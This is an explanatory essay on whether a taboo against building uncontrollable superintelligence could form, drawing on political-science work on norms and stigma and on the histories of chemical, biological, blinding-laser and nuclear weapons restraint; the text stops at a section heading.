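# Whether a taboo against building uncontrollable superintelligence could form

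## What a taboo is and how one forms

A taboo is a norm so strong that people see breaking it as shameful or unthinkable, not just against their interests. The most familiar taboos govern food, sex and the treatment of the dead, but some govern technology. Armies have mostly not used poison gas or nuclear weapons, and most biologists who could try to clone a human being don't. Law, fear of retaliation, the uselessness of the technology, or the disgrace of going ahead could explain this restraint. Political scientists have studied disgrace mainly in connection with weapons.

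Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though proposed laws vary in how they define it. A system is uncontrollable if its makers could not reliably correct, restrict or shut it down. One possible route to such a system is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Much of the work involved is dual use, meaning that it serves both accepted and condemned purposes. A laboratory that wants better medicines and one that wants superintelligence may buy the same chips and run much the same experiments. Whether building uncontrollable superintelligence could become shameful, before or alongside a law requiring restraint, depends on how taboos form and on whether anyone can tell a real taboo from claims made for convenience.

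### Norm, taboo and stigma

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) uses political science's definition of a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Identity matters because a norm for doctors, for example, defines how a good doctor behaves, so a doctor who ignores it risks more than a fine. Norms vary in strength and may hold in only one region. They are not always admirable, since slavery rested on a norm that slaveholders and many others thought right.

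A norm is also distinct from the behaviour it concerns, since everyone might refrain from something because it does not work. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look for evidence of norms in what people say, especially in how they justify their actions. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence of a norm against mines, because without one it would not have needed to explain.

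Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, describes a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition, concerned with danger and applied to things that people do not do, say or touch. The nuclear taboo has a boundary clear enough that most observers agree when someone has crossed it, and people expect awful or unknowable consequences from crossing it. The taboo is also partly a matter of belief. Leaders were already speaking of a nuclear taboo in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of restraint, and Tannenwald thinks such talk can change what people do. Breaking a taboo does not necessarily give others permission to do the same, whereas when one side breaks a custom based on reciprocity, the other feels free to follow.

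Stigma is the mark of disgrace that attaches to an act, a thing or those associated with it. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) applies the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on the stigma of individuals to the conduct of states. Stigmatizing someone involves labelling them, tying the label to a stereotype, separating "them" from "us", and finally taking away their status and treating them worse. The Corruption Perceptions Index labels countries and even affects how much aid they get, but such a label is not full stigma unless status loss and discrimination follow. Stigma can persist after the conduct that caused it has stopped.

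A taboo can condemn using a technology (a use taboo), possessing it, or building it at all (a development taboo). The nuclear taboo covers use, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep their arsenals pending disarmament. Tannenwald contrasts the nuclear taboo with the Hindu taboo on eating beef, because nuclear states may acquire the weapons and openly prepare to use them. The chemical weapons ban also covers production and stockpiles.

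A taboo against use would help little with uncontrollable superintelligence. If the makers cannot correct or shut down a system, the danger may begin as soon as it exists, and there may be no later point at which shame could stop anyone. The taboo would have to cover development, which is harder to police than the use of nuclear weapons because a nuclear explosion is very public, while AI research happens indoors and, being dual use, looks like other research.

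### From a few campaigners to most states

Realists in international relations think that power and security drive states, so they expect states to follow norms only when their interests allow it. Constructivists think that shared ideas and identities shape what states want. Most theory about how taboos form is constructivist, though Finnemore and Sikkink stress that people who campaign for a norm can be as calculating as anyone else.

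"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" divides the development of a norm into emergence, a cascade from state to state, and internalization. Emergence starts with people who call an act wrong. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to persuade commanders that captured medical staff and supplies were not spoils of war. Such "norm entrepreneurs" always face older norms that conflict with theirs, and sometimes they have to behave badly to be noticed. Suffragettes, for example, broke windows, went on hunger strike and refused to pay taxes. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organization to work from. They can rarely coerce a powerful state, so they persuade it, appealing to feeling as much as to fact.

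Naming an act as wrong involves sorting both objects and actors. Tannenwald observes that anyone who wants to stigmatize an object must first put it in a separate category from similar things, as a United Nations commission did in 1948 when it defined "weapons of mass destruction". Governments and campaigners also sort actors into the civilized and the deviant. According to *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999), helping to regulate warfare has been one mark of a "civilized" state since the nineteenth century, and the nuclear taboo later became part of the same idea. The word "civilized" has an unattractive history, since European states once used "standards of civilization" to decide who belonged to international society. Adler-Nissen thinks that the sorting does more than enforce values states already share, because states are so unsure what normal conduct is that they need a deviant to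 show them its limits.

Tannenwald finds four pathways that worked together to move governments in the nuclear case. Social movements and international organizations put pressure on leaders from below. Rival states denounce weapons that favour the other side, as the Soviet Union denounced the American bomb; Tannenwald thinks this propaganda was effective partly because activists, developing countries and UN bodies were saying similar things. Individual leaders hold back because they think using the weapon is wrong or have come to doubt that it is useful. Finally, restraint becomes an expectation when states repeat it often enough, whatever their motives. A state that held back because it had too few bombs still added to the record of non-use.

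Researchers have measured how norms spread from state to state better than any other part of the process. Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 until 1930, to win the vote in twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed then. Some forty-eight countries followed in the next twenty years, even where nobody at home was pressing for it. The ban on anti-personnel land mines had the support of 60 states in May 1997, again about a third, and by December 124 had joined the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink infer that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of states adopt it. After that point, governments join because they want to belong and to look legitimate at home and abroad, and because leaders like to think well of themselves.

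The one-third figure is a rough regularity. Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses about it tentative, and they say that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and could not predict when one would. It also matters which states join. They call a state critical if the norm's purpose suffers without it. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support in 1997 counted in a way that the support of a country without mines could not. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out of the treaty, but that precedent is less reassuring for a technology that only a handful of countries could build. Giving up land mines does good even if some countries keep theirs, whereas a single country that builds an uncontrollable system might defeat the purpose for everyone.

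Law helps a norm develop but isn't essential. A treaty defines what counts as a violation and lets states coordinate their disapproval, but women's suffrage began spreading rapidly among countries before any international rule on it existed. Once a norm is fully established, people stop arguing about it, as few now debate whether slavery is useful. Professional training does much to establish norms this firmly, because it teaches doctors, soldiers and economists what to value as well as what to do. Something similar could presumably happen among computer scientists.

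Most of the literature describes norms that succeeded, which makes the process look smoother than it is. Many emerging norms never reach a tipping point. Some of the same people who campaigned against slavery and for women's votes also ran a powerful campaign against alcohol, which failed. Finnemore and Sikkink collect several suggestions about which norms are more likely to succeed: those that are clear and specific rather than vague, those that prohibit bodily harm to innocent people, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short, and those that resemble an older prohibition, as the rule against gas resembled the rule against poison. Richard Price, who studied the chemical weapons taboo, doubted that a norm's content decides whether it succeeds, arguing that gas was no more terrible than other weapons that escaped prohibition. If content does matter, the prospects for a taboo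 against uncontrollable superintelligence are mixed. The harm that opponents of superintelligence fear is bodily and would fall on bystanders, but nobody has suffered it yet, and the chain from a research project to a death is long and disputed.

According to E-IR, a publication on international relations, the leaders of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) knew the academic work on stigmatizing weapons and deliberately portrayed the bomb and its defenders as immoral pariahs. Non-nuclear states later negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. The method can evidently produce a treaty, but that doesn't show it can persuade the governments that have the technology.

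### What a taboo does, and how the shamed respond

The most obvious effect of a norm is to discourage or rule out something people want to do. Tannenwald calls this effect regulative and adds a deeper, constitutive one. A norm also shapes the categories in which people think and their idea of who they are. A leader influenced only by the regulative effect reasons that using a weapon would outrage allies and that the consequences would be too serious. A leader influenced by the constitutive effect thinks "we just don't do things like this" and may never weigh the consequences. This difference matters in practice because the first leader might decide differently if the allies changed their minds.

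By drawing attention to one class of weapons, a taboo can also shield others from criticism. Tannenwald suggests that the nuclear taboo may have done this for conventional arms. A taboo on superintelligence could similarly make any AI that falls just short of what it prohibits seem acceptable, however dangerous that AI is.

Those who bear a stigma do not simply submit to it. Adler-Nissen distinguishes three responses:

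| Response | What the stigmatized state does | Example | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Accepts the judgement and works to become normal | Germany | The stigma changes and the shared norm grows stronger |
| Rejection | Agrees that the conduct is shameful but denies being guilty of it | Austria | The state passes as normal and its accusers are embarrassed |
| Counter-stigmatization | Wears the stigma as a badge of honour | Cuba | The accusers come to look like the transgressors |

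West Germany is the clearest case. It sought the approval of the countries that had condemned it, helped to found the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and joined NATO in 1955. Over the following decades, German leaders won other countries' respect for the way they reckoned with Nazism. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a study of Russia and the West, adds evasion as a fourth response.

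A state's response depends heavily on whether it shares the norm behind the accusation, and also on its resources. Poor states recovering from war may have to accept foreign norms to get help, while very powerful ones may feel able to ignore shaming. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, many governments branded it an aggressor, isolated its diplomats and imposed sanctions, but in 2022 it invaded Ukraine on a larger scale. *When Stigmatization Fails* attributes the failure mainly to the governments doing the shaming, which could not keep a committed group together or impose severe enough penalties, and partly to Russia's success in turning the accusation back on them.

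Goffman developed his idea of stigma for individuals, but there is no obvious reason it should not also apply to firms and scientists. A company attacked for reckless research could apologize and stop, which would strengthen a taboo. It could also insist that its own work is careful, or boast of its daring, and neither response would strengthen the taboo.

### Five tests of a taboo

Realists suspect that most talk of taboos is prudence described in moral terms. Five tests help to distinguish a taboo from prudence, and they apply to weapons, medical techniques and computer programs.

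1. Actors do not seriously consider the option. Once people have internalized a norm, they conform almost automatically. The difficulty is that an option nobody raises leaves little trace in the record, and that people also ignore options that are merely useless.
2. Those who take the option hide it or deny it. Concealment suggests that they expect disgrace. Public excuses, like the American ones about mines in Korea, show a weaker norm. Secrecy also protects ordinary military and commercial advantage, so it counts only where exposure would bring shame as well as help a rival.
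3. The burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead. Tannenwald uses this as a measuring device. In 1945 the few American officials with doubts about the atomic bomb had to argue their case; in later wars the advocates of using it increasingly had to argue theirs.
4. Third parties punish violators at some cost to themselves. Condemnation is cheap, and a government that gives up trade or an ally in order to punish has shown more. Finnemore and Sikkink credit the rules on chemical and biological weapons with helping states to coordinate near-universal sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991.
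5. Restraint holds when violation would pay. This is the most demanding test, and realism predicts that norms will fail it. Tannenwald's case for a nuclear taboo leans on it, since nuclear states held back even from enemies who could not retaliate in kind.

A prohibition can pass some of these tests and fail others. Researchers have directly challenged the nuclear prohibition on the first and the last. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that the American public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and that its attitudes depended largely on military usefulness. This suggests that the public does not regard nuclear use as unthinkable, though the survey does not settle how leaders would choose. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that dividing all explanations into "rationalist" and "normative" hides distinct pathways to restraint. Tannenwald had conceded part of this point.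 A shortage of suitable weapons looks like a purely practical obstacle, but it may exist because earlier moral unease affected what governments chose to prepare, so evidence on the fifth test will seldom be clear.

### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Restraint is more common than the history of arms races suggests. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, described dozens of delayed or abandoned technologies in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Elsewhere he has put the full list at about 160 candidate cases, though many need much more analysis. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early counterpart of the internet. In England, inventors and investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had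 outlawed them.

Maas argues that even a long list is probably an undercount, because failed arms control is remembered while machines that nobody built get little attention, and later observers tend to assume that those machines could never have worked. The argument is fair, though that assumption is sometimes correct. Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish and that some projects ended because their backers judged them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Others ended because of political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. The restraint appears to reflect real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases.

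The electric car shows how easily an apparent precedent can be called into doubt. It held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and Maas attributes its decline to cultural preference, because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, replying to the essay online, thought poor batteries were a more likely cause and pointed out that the average energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If batteries were the cause, the electric car lost because it was worse, and its decline has no bearing on taboos.

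AI Impacts, a research group, applies a stricter test and looks for cases in which people had a real incentive to proceed but held back out of concern for others. Fewer cases pass, and the group lists many of its own candidates, such as the genetic engineering of humans, as plausible but not yet investigated. One of the better cases is the avoidance of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from the same group, estimates that such trials might have brought forward the deployment of covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Despite these potential benefits, researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after several vaccines had passed conventional testing and approval. Ethical unease seems to have motivated this restraint, but review boards with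 the power to refuse permission enforced it, so it did not depend on shame alone.

Maas did not expect restraint to come easily for AI. Past restraint came more readily where a technology had a long, uncertain path to completion and no profitable products along the way, where a single institution owned the work, or where the public disliked the technology. In 2022, Maas judged all of these features to be weaker or missing in AI.

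## Chemical and biological weapons: from banning use to banning development

Governments first promised not to use poison gas in 1899, but they did not promise to stop developing it until 1993. In 1972 they promised to stop developing biological weapons. Chemical and biological weapons provide the fullest record of a ban on use expanding to cover development. A taboo against uncontrollable superintelligence would have to cover development from the start.

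### From the battlefield to the factory

In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, agreed at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised only to give up projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas. The promise applied only in wars between parties to the declaration and lapsed if a non-party joined the fighting. Germany was a party, and on 22 April 1915 its army released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). The gas came from cylinders, not shells, so Germany could claim to have kept to the letter of the declaration. Over the next three years, the two sides used 17 different toxic agents.

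Few of the officials who dealt with gas after the First World War wanted a new rule. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) describes a League of Nations commission of military officers that in 1920 called gas fundamentally cruel, though no more so than other common methods, and considered a ban on laboratory research out of the question. The 1925 agreement grew out of a conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed restricting exports of poison gas, and delegates objected that countries without a chemical industry would then have no answer to neighbours that could make their own. No one had a good way to separate trade in war gases from ordinary trade in the same chemicals. The delegates could agree to ban use but had no mandate to go further.

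The delegates also banned biological warfare, which hardly anyone had tried. The Polish delegate, General Sosnkowski, argued that nobody could confine microbes to a chosen area, so they would spread to whole populations whatever the attacker intended. The American delegate accepted the addition at once and called such warfare "so revolting and so foul" that all civilized nations must condemn it. Sosnkowski's argument rested largely on the loss of control, which is also the main objection to superintelligence.

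The operative words of the four agreements show how the prohibition widened:

| Agreement | Operative words | What remained lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration, 1899 | "agree to abstain from the use" | Making gas; releasing it by other means; using it against outsiders |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | "accept this prohibition"; "agree to extend this prohibition" | Making and stockpiling; in practice, retaliation |
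| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" | Research; protective and peaceful work |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | never "to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain", nor to use | Toxic chemicals for permitted purposes |

The parties to the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), usually called the Geneva Protocol, made their promise only to one another. Many added that they would no longer consider themselves bound if an enemy broke it. Under the later conventions, however, each party commits itself separately, so another's violation does not release it.

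Between the Protocol and the conventions, the major powers made gas in enormous quantities. Germany developed the nerve agents tabun and sarin, and both sides in the Cold War built up stockpiles. Negotiators dealt with biological weapons first, after the United States had renounced its own in 1969. *About the Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 187 parties to the resulting treaty, but the treaty provides for no inspectors and does not ban research.

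Talks on chemical weapons took two decades to produce a treaty, but this one did provide for inspectors. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), credits the talks' success to the waning of the Cold War and to alarm at Iraq's gas attacks on Iran.

### How gas became disgraceful

Richard Price traced the chemical weapons taboo using genealogy, a method that follows how people come to regard some practices as normal and others as unthinkable, and that allows for the role of chance. Price and Tannenwald summarize the argument in *Norms and Deterrence*.

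Gas weapons descended from poison, which people had long regarded as a weapon of the weak and the treacherous. *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, an entry on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, links the declaration to customary rules against poison and unnecessary suffering. *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* records that diplomats had written both rules into a declaration in Brussels in 1874, but no one ratified it.

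It also helped that no army had a gas shell in 1899, so no generals had an existing weapon to protect. Delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The ban failed completely in the First World War, but later negotiators could present their own bans as restating an existing rule. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed between the wars to prohibit gas without the 1899 ban.

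The chemical industry and the gas-warfare lobby also unintentionally helped the revival. In the 1920s, especially in Britain and the United States, they exaggerated the danger of new agents to win tariffs and save chemical warfare departments from closure. Opponents of gas were making the same claims, so hardly anyone contradicted them, and the alarm led to demands for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute prohibition. The treaty containing it never took effect, because France disliked its provisions on submarines, but the wording of the prohibition went into the Geneva Protocol.

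This history supports Price's doubt that the horror of gas explains the taboo. It also makes the taboo harder to copy, since nobody could have planned on the gas lobby's help or the indifference of the delegates in The Hague.

### Was gas useless, or did fear of retaliation prevent its use?

Realists have a simpler explanation, that states ban only weapons they do not much want. Gas had obvious drawbacks, since the wind could turn, the supplies were a burden, and soldiers could protect themselves against it better than against most new weapons. But armies repeatedly judged it useful. The United States did not use gas in the Pacific war, although Price and Tannenwald argue that it would have been very effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels and that the United States had no reason to fear retaliation in kind.

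Fear of retaliation explains more of the restraint in Europe, where both sides issued warnings. Price and Tannenwald accept this but note that governments routinely risked retaliation with incendiary bombs and submarines. They argue that retaliation with gas seemed much more frightening because diplomacy had already set gas apart as a threshold. The armies were also unprepared to use gas, partly because legal and moral opposition had kept it from becoming a standard weapon.

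They also list wars in which countries refrained from using gas even though the enemy could not have retaliated in kind, including those in Spain, Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. Vietnam belongs on the list only if tear gas and herbicides don't count as chemical weapons, since American forces used both heavily there.

The cases in which countries did use gas support the realist explanation better. Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan against China, Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq against Iran and its own Kurds. None of the victims had a comparable arsenal. Price and Tannenwald see a distinction between "civilized" and "uncivilized" enemies in these cases. Italy claimed that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilized nation, and Iraq's foreign minister, defending his country's use of gas in 1988, told his audience that they lived on "a civilized continent". But fear of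 retaliation would also explain why these victims were chosen. The American decision not to use gas in the Pacific war is the best evidence against deterrence, though the distinction between civilized and uncivilized enemies explains it no better, since wartime Americans seldom described the Japanese as civilized. President Roosevelt's personal dislike of gas probably contributed to that decision.

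Deterrence and stigma seem to have worked together. Price and Tannenwald think that without the stigma, gas might well have become an ordinary weapon, and leaders would have had no special threshold to fear crossing by using it.

### One chemical, two purposes

Technical committees of the League later found a way to tell weapons from industrial products. The general-purpose criterion, which both conventions use, bans a substance based on why someone holds it rather than what it is.

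Chlorine shows how it works. The world produces and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, far too much for inspectors to follow. Under the 1993 convention, any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes counts as toxic, so chlorine does. A toxic chemical is a weapon by default, unless its holder intends it for one of four permitted purposes:

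- peaceful work in fields such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not rely on toxicity
- law enforcement

The type and quantity of the chemical must also suit the purpose. A waterworks can therefore keep enough chlorine to disinfect its supply without holding a chemical weapon, but the same chlorine becomes one if a helicopter crew drops a cylinder of it on a town.

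The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which set out what governments and inspectors should report and check. The lists include thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink that a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step, but not chlorine. The schedules do not define what a weapon is. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone intends it as one. The rule therefore covers agents that nobody has invented yet. The Trench notes that Russia tends to stress the schedules rather than intent, which makes the prohibition look narrower.

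A rule based on purpose would be hard to apply to superintelligence. A company might build an uncontrollable system sincerely hoping to cure disease, but good intentions would not make the system easier to shut down. The rule would instead have to depend on what a system can do and whether its makers can control it.

### Why the chemical industry changed sides

American chemical companies had successfully lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol, which the United States did not ratify until 1975. According to OTA, they changed their minds after public anger over the use of napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in the Vietnam War convinced them that military work could badly damage their reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of American production capacity, began supporting a global ban in 1978.

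OTA gives three reasons for the industry's support. The industry no longer made chemical weapons and had no financial stake in them, it preferred helping to write the treaty to having one imposed on it, and opposing a ban would have looked terrible. Companies also benefited from taking part. Their experts shaped the inspections to protect trade secrets, and in 1991 they asked negotiators to extend inspections to many more kinds of plant around the world, which would have spread the burden beyond the mostly Western makers of dual-use chemicals. By the time the Senate debated ratification, exports were also at stake. In a letter reproduced in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president warned that staying out of the treaty could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales.

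Some companies went beyond lobbying in 1990, when American firms, including a subsidiary of Occidental, refused to sell the Army an ingredient for new nerve-gas munitions and the government failed to force them to. A development taboo would require AI companies to do something similar. But nerve gas was a negligible part of the chemical business, whereas more capable models are the main product of the leading AI companies.

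### Destroyed stockpiles and secret programs

The chemical convention has led to the destruction of all declared chemical weapons. The OPCW has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. Eight states had declared weapons, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts Russia's share at roughly 40,000 tonnes and America's at nearly 30,000. The last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, was destroyed at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

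These totals cover only what governments declared. AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) named Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspected of keeping undeclared stockpiles. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the convention.

The largest known violation was the Soviet biological weapons program. The Soviet Union was one of the three official keepers of the 1972 convention, but soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organization for vaccines and other biotechnology. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and worked on turning plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist,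 Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

Chemical violations have been easier to see. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops through much of the 1980s, and its attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed as many as 5,000 people. In August 2013 sarin killed hundreds in Ghouta, outside Damascus; the American government put the toll above 1,400. Syria then joined the convention and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. OPCW investigators found that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

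Western governments also hold Russia responsible for using Novichok, a family of Soviet nerve agents, to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces in Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies all of these accusations.

### What the denials show

Price thinks such denials strengthen the taboo. In *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013), written soon after Ghouta, Price noted that both sides in Syria denied using gas, and took this as a sign that a government could not use it openly and still expect to be accepted as a legitimate state. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price argued that earlier users of gas had also helped make it seem aberrant by refusing to admit they had used it.

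Secrecy and denial are better evidence of a taboo against using these weapons than of one against producing them. Iranian soldiers knew they had been gassed, so Iraq's denials must have been meant for other governments. The denials could reflect fear of sanctions more than shame, but governments would hardly threaten special sanctions over gas if they thought it an ordinary weapon. The secrecy of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, is weaker evidence because it also served a military purpose. The prospect of exposure led the Soviet Union to hide the program rather than end it.

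The arguments for using gas have changed too. In 1915 Germany openly defended gas as no crueller than guns and howitzers. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed argued that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. By 1988 the burden of proof had moved to those who wanted to use gas, and Iraq was endorsing the general rule while pleading self-defence as an exception.

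It is less clear that leaders find gas unthinkable. In July 1944 Churchill asked the British chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded calculation of whether gassing Germany would be worthwhile, and they advised against it mainly on practical grounds. Restraint held in the Pacific, but governments have used gas when it looked useful and the victims were weak, as in Iraq and Syria.

Outsiders have punished violators unevenly and with only small sacrifices of their own. Western governments kept helping Iraq after it used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. The gas attack on Ghouta, in Syria, had more effect. Price observed in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that it moved outsiders to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. The United States bombed Syrian targets after a sarin attack in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France after the Douma attack. More than twenty governments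 expelled Russian diplomats over the Skripal poisoning.

By these tests, there is a real taboo against using gas, though states sometimes break it. The case for a separate taboo against developing it is weaker. For most of the twentieth century the major powers stockpiled gas without much embarrassment, and they destroyed their stocks under a treaty with inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a vast scale. Development is also harder to detect than use, because victims and journalists can expose a gas attack, while it usually takes an inspector or a defector to expose a laboratory.

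### A ban before deployment

In a more recent case, governments banned the use of blinding lasers before any army had used them on any scale. In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna added a protocol to an existing convention on conventional weapons. The protocol forbids its parties to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. At the time, the United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company had offered a portable one for sale.

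Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding laser weapons in the 1980s, and the Red Cross brought together doctors, lawyers and soldiers to discuss what sudden, incurable blindness would mean. Human Rights Watch publicized the American laser projects. The Pentagon resisted a ban at first, but it reversed its position in 1995 and cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that autumn. No army has since blinded enemy soldiers with lasers as a regular method of war.

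The ban on blinding lasers is evidence that governments can condemn a harm before people suffer it on a large scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes banning superintelligence before it exists. But blindness is an injury that anyone can imagine, and armies gave up little because they had other ways to disable a soldier. They kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, and the protocol exempts blindness that occurs as a side effect of lawful laser use. It also bans only use and transfer, so a government can develop and store a blinding laser without breaking it.

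## Nuclear weapons: use is shunned, possession is permitted to a few

The rules on nuclear weapons are less equal than the chemical and biological weapons conventions, which forbid the same things to every country that joins. No government has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although the nuclear powers built about 125,000 warheads in the first seven decades of the atomic age. Most countries have promised never to own one, but the main treaty lets five countries keep theirs for now, and four others have arsenals outside it. A prohibition that binds weaker states while exempting the most powerful is a hierarchical taboo. A ban on superintelligence could be hierarchical too, because so few countries could build it.

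### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

Tannenwald looked for the taboo on use in three American wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. When Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised President Truman against atomic bombing on largely practical grounds. They had few bombs and wanted them for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Diplomats worried about disgrace, and one State Department official warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", so using it would harm the United States even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombing. After Truman let slip at a press conference that the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

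Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, had more bombs and fewer scruples about using them. On seven occasions that spring, the National Security Council discussed using them, and Eisenhower agreed with the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. In May the council approved a contingency plan for attacking China, in which mustard gas would drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions and expose them to atomic weapons. China accepted armistice terms within weeks, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

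The plan suggests that nuclear use was not yet unthinkable in 1953. But both men treated the taboo as a real obstacle even in private meetings, where they had no foreign audience to bluff. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use the bomb, given the state of world opinion.

Tannenwald describes how the Eisenhower administration then tried, from 1953 until about 1958, to overcome the emerging taboo by making small nuclear weapons seem ordinary. The armed services built them into their war plans, NATO adopted a policy of using them first against a Soviet conventional attack, and Dulles publicly attacked the "false distinction" between nuclear and conventional arms. Meanwhile, hydrogen bomb tests were scattering fallout around the world, radioactive strontium had turned up in milk products, and a protest movement was spreading through North America, Western Europe and Japan. By 1958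 Eisenhower was complaining that world opinion was more powerful than the new weapons. Five years of resistance by the government with the most to lose from a taboo had failed to stop it.

Vietnam was a harder test, since the United States lost that war without using its nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had mattered very little, and that nuclear strikes on ports, bridges and railways might well have killed fewer people than the war did. Officials did fear drawing China into the fighting, but many would not even consider using nuclear weapons. In 1965 the physicist Samuel Cohen described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that would use a nuclear explosion just to propel metal projectiles, so that the target suffered only conventional damage. The planners rejected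 them all, even a version in which the explosion would take place inside the United States. When General Westmoreland set up a secret group in 1968 to study a nuclear defence of the besieged base at Khe Sanh, Washington closed it for fear of a leak.

A 1969 plan called Duck Hook included possible nuclear strikes on mountain passes on the enemy's supply routes. President Nixon cancelled it after huge protests against the Vietnam War. Tannenwald concludes that Nixon did not think using nuclear weapons was wrong but had to take into account the many people who did.

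The 1991 Gulf War is an easier case, because the American-led coalition could win without nuclear weapons. Still, Iraq's army, massed in the desert away from civilians, was about as suitable a nuclear target as planners could hope for. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas, though his government kept Iraq uncertain about this. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, that they should not even think about using nuclear weapons, but Cheney wanted the option examined anyway. According to Powell's memoirs, the resulting study found that it would take a considerable number of small weapons to do serious damage to a single dispersed armoured division, and he then had the study destroyed. As in Korea, both disgust at nuclear weapons and doubt about their military value weighed against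 using them.

The war also supported Tannenwald's suggestion that the nuclear taboo shields other weapons from criticism. Coalition forces used fuel-air explosives that officers compared to a small nuclear bomb. Coalition forces also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died from the resulting disease and shortages.

### A taboo or a habit of prudence?

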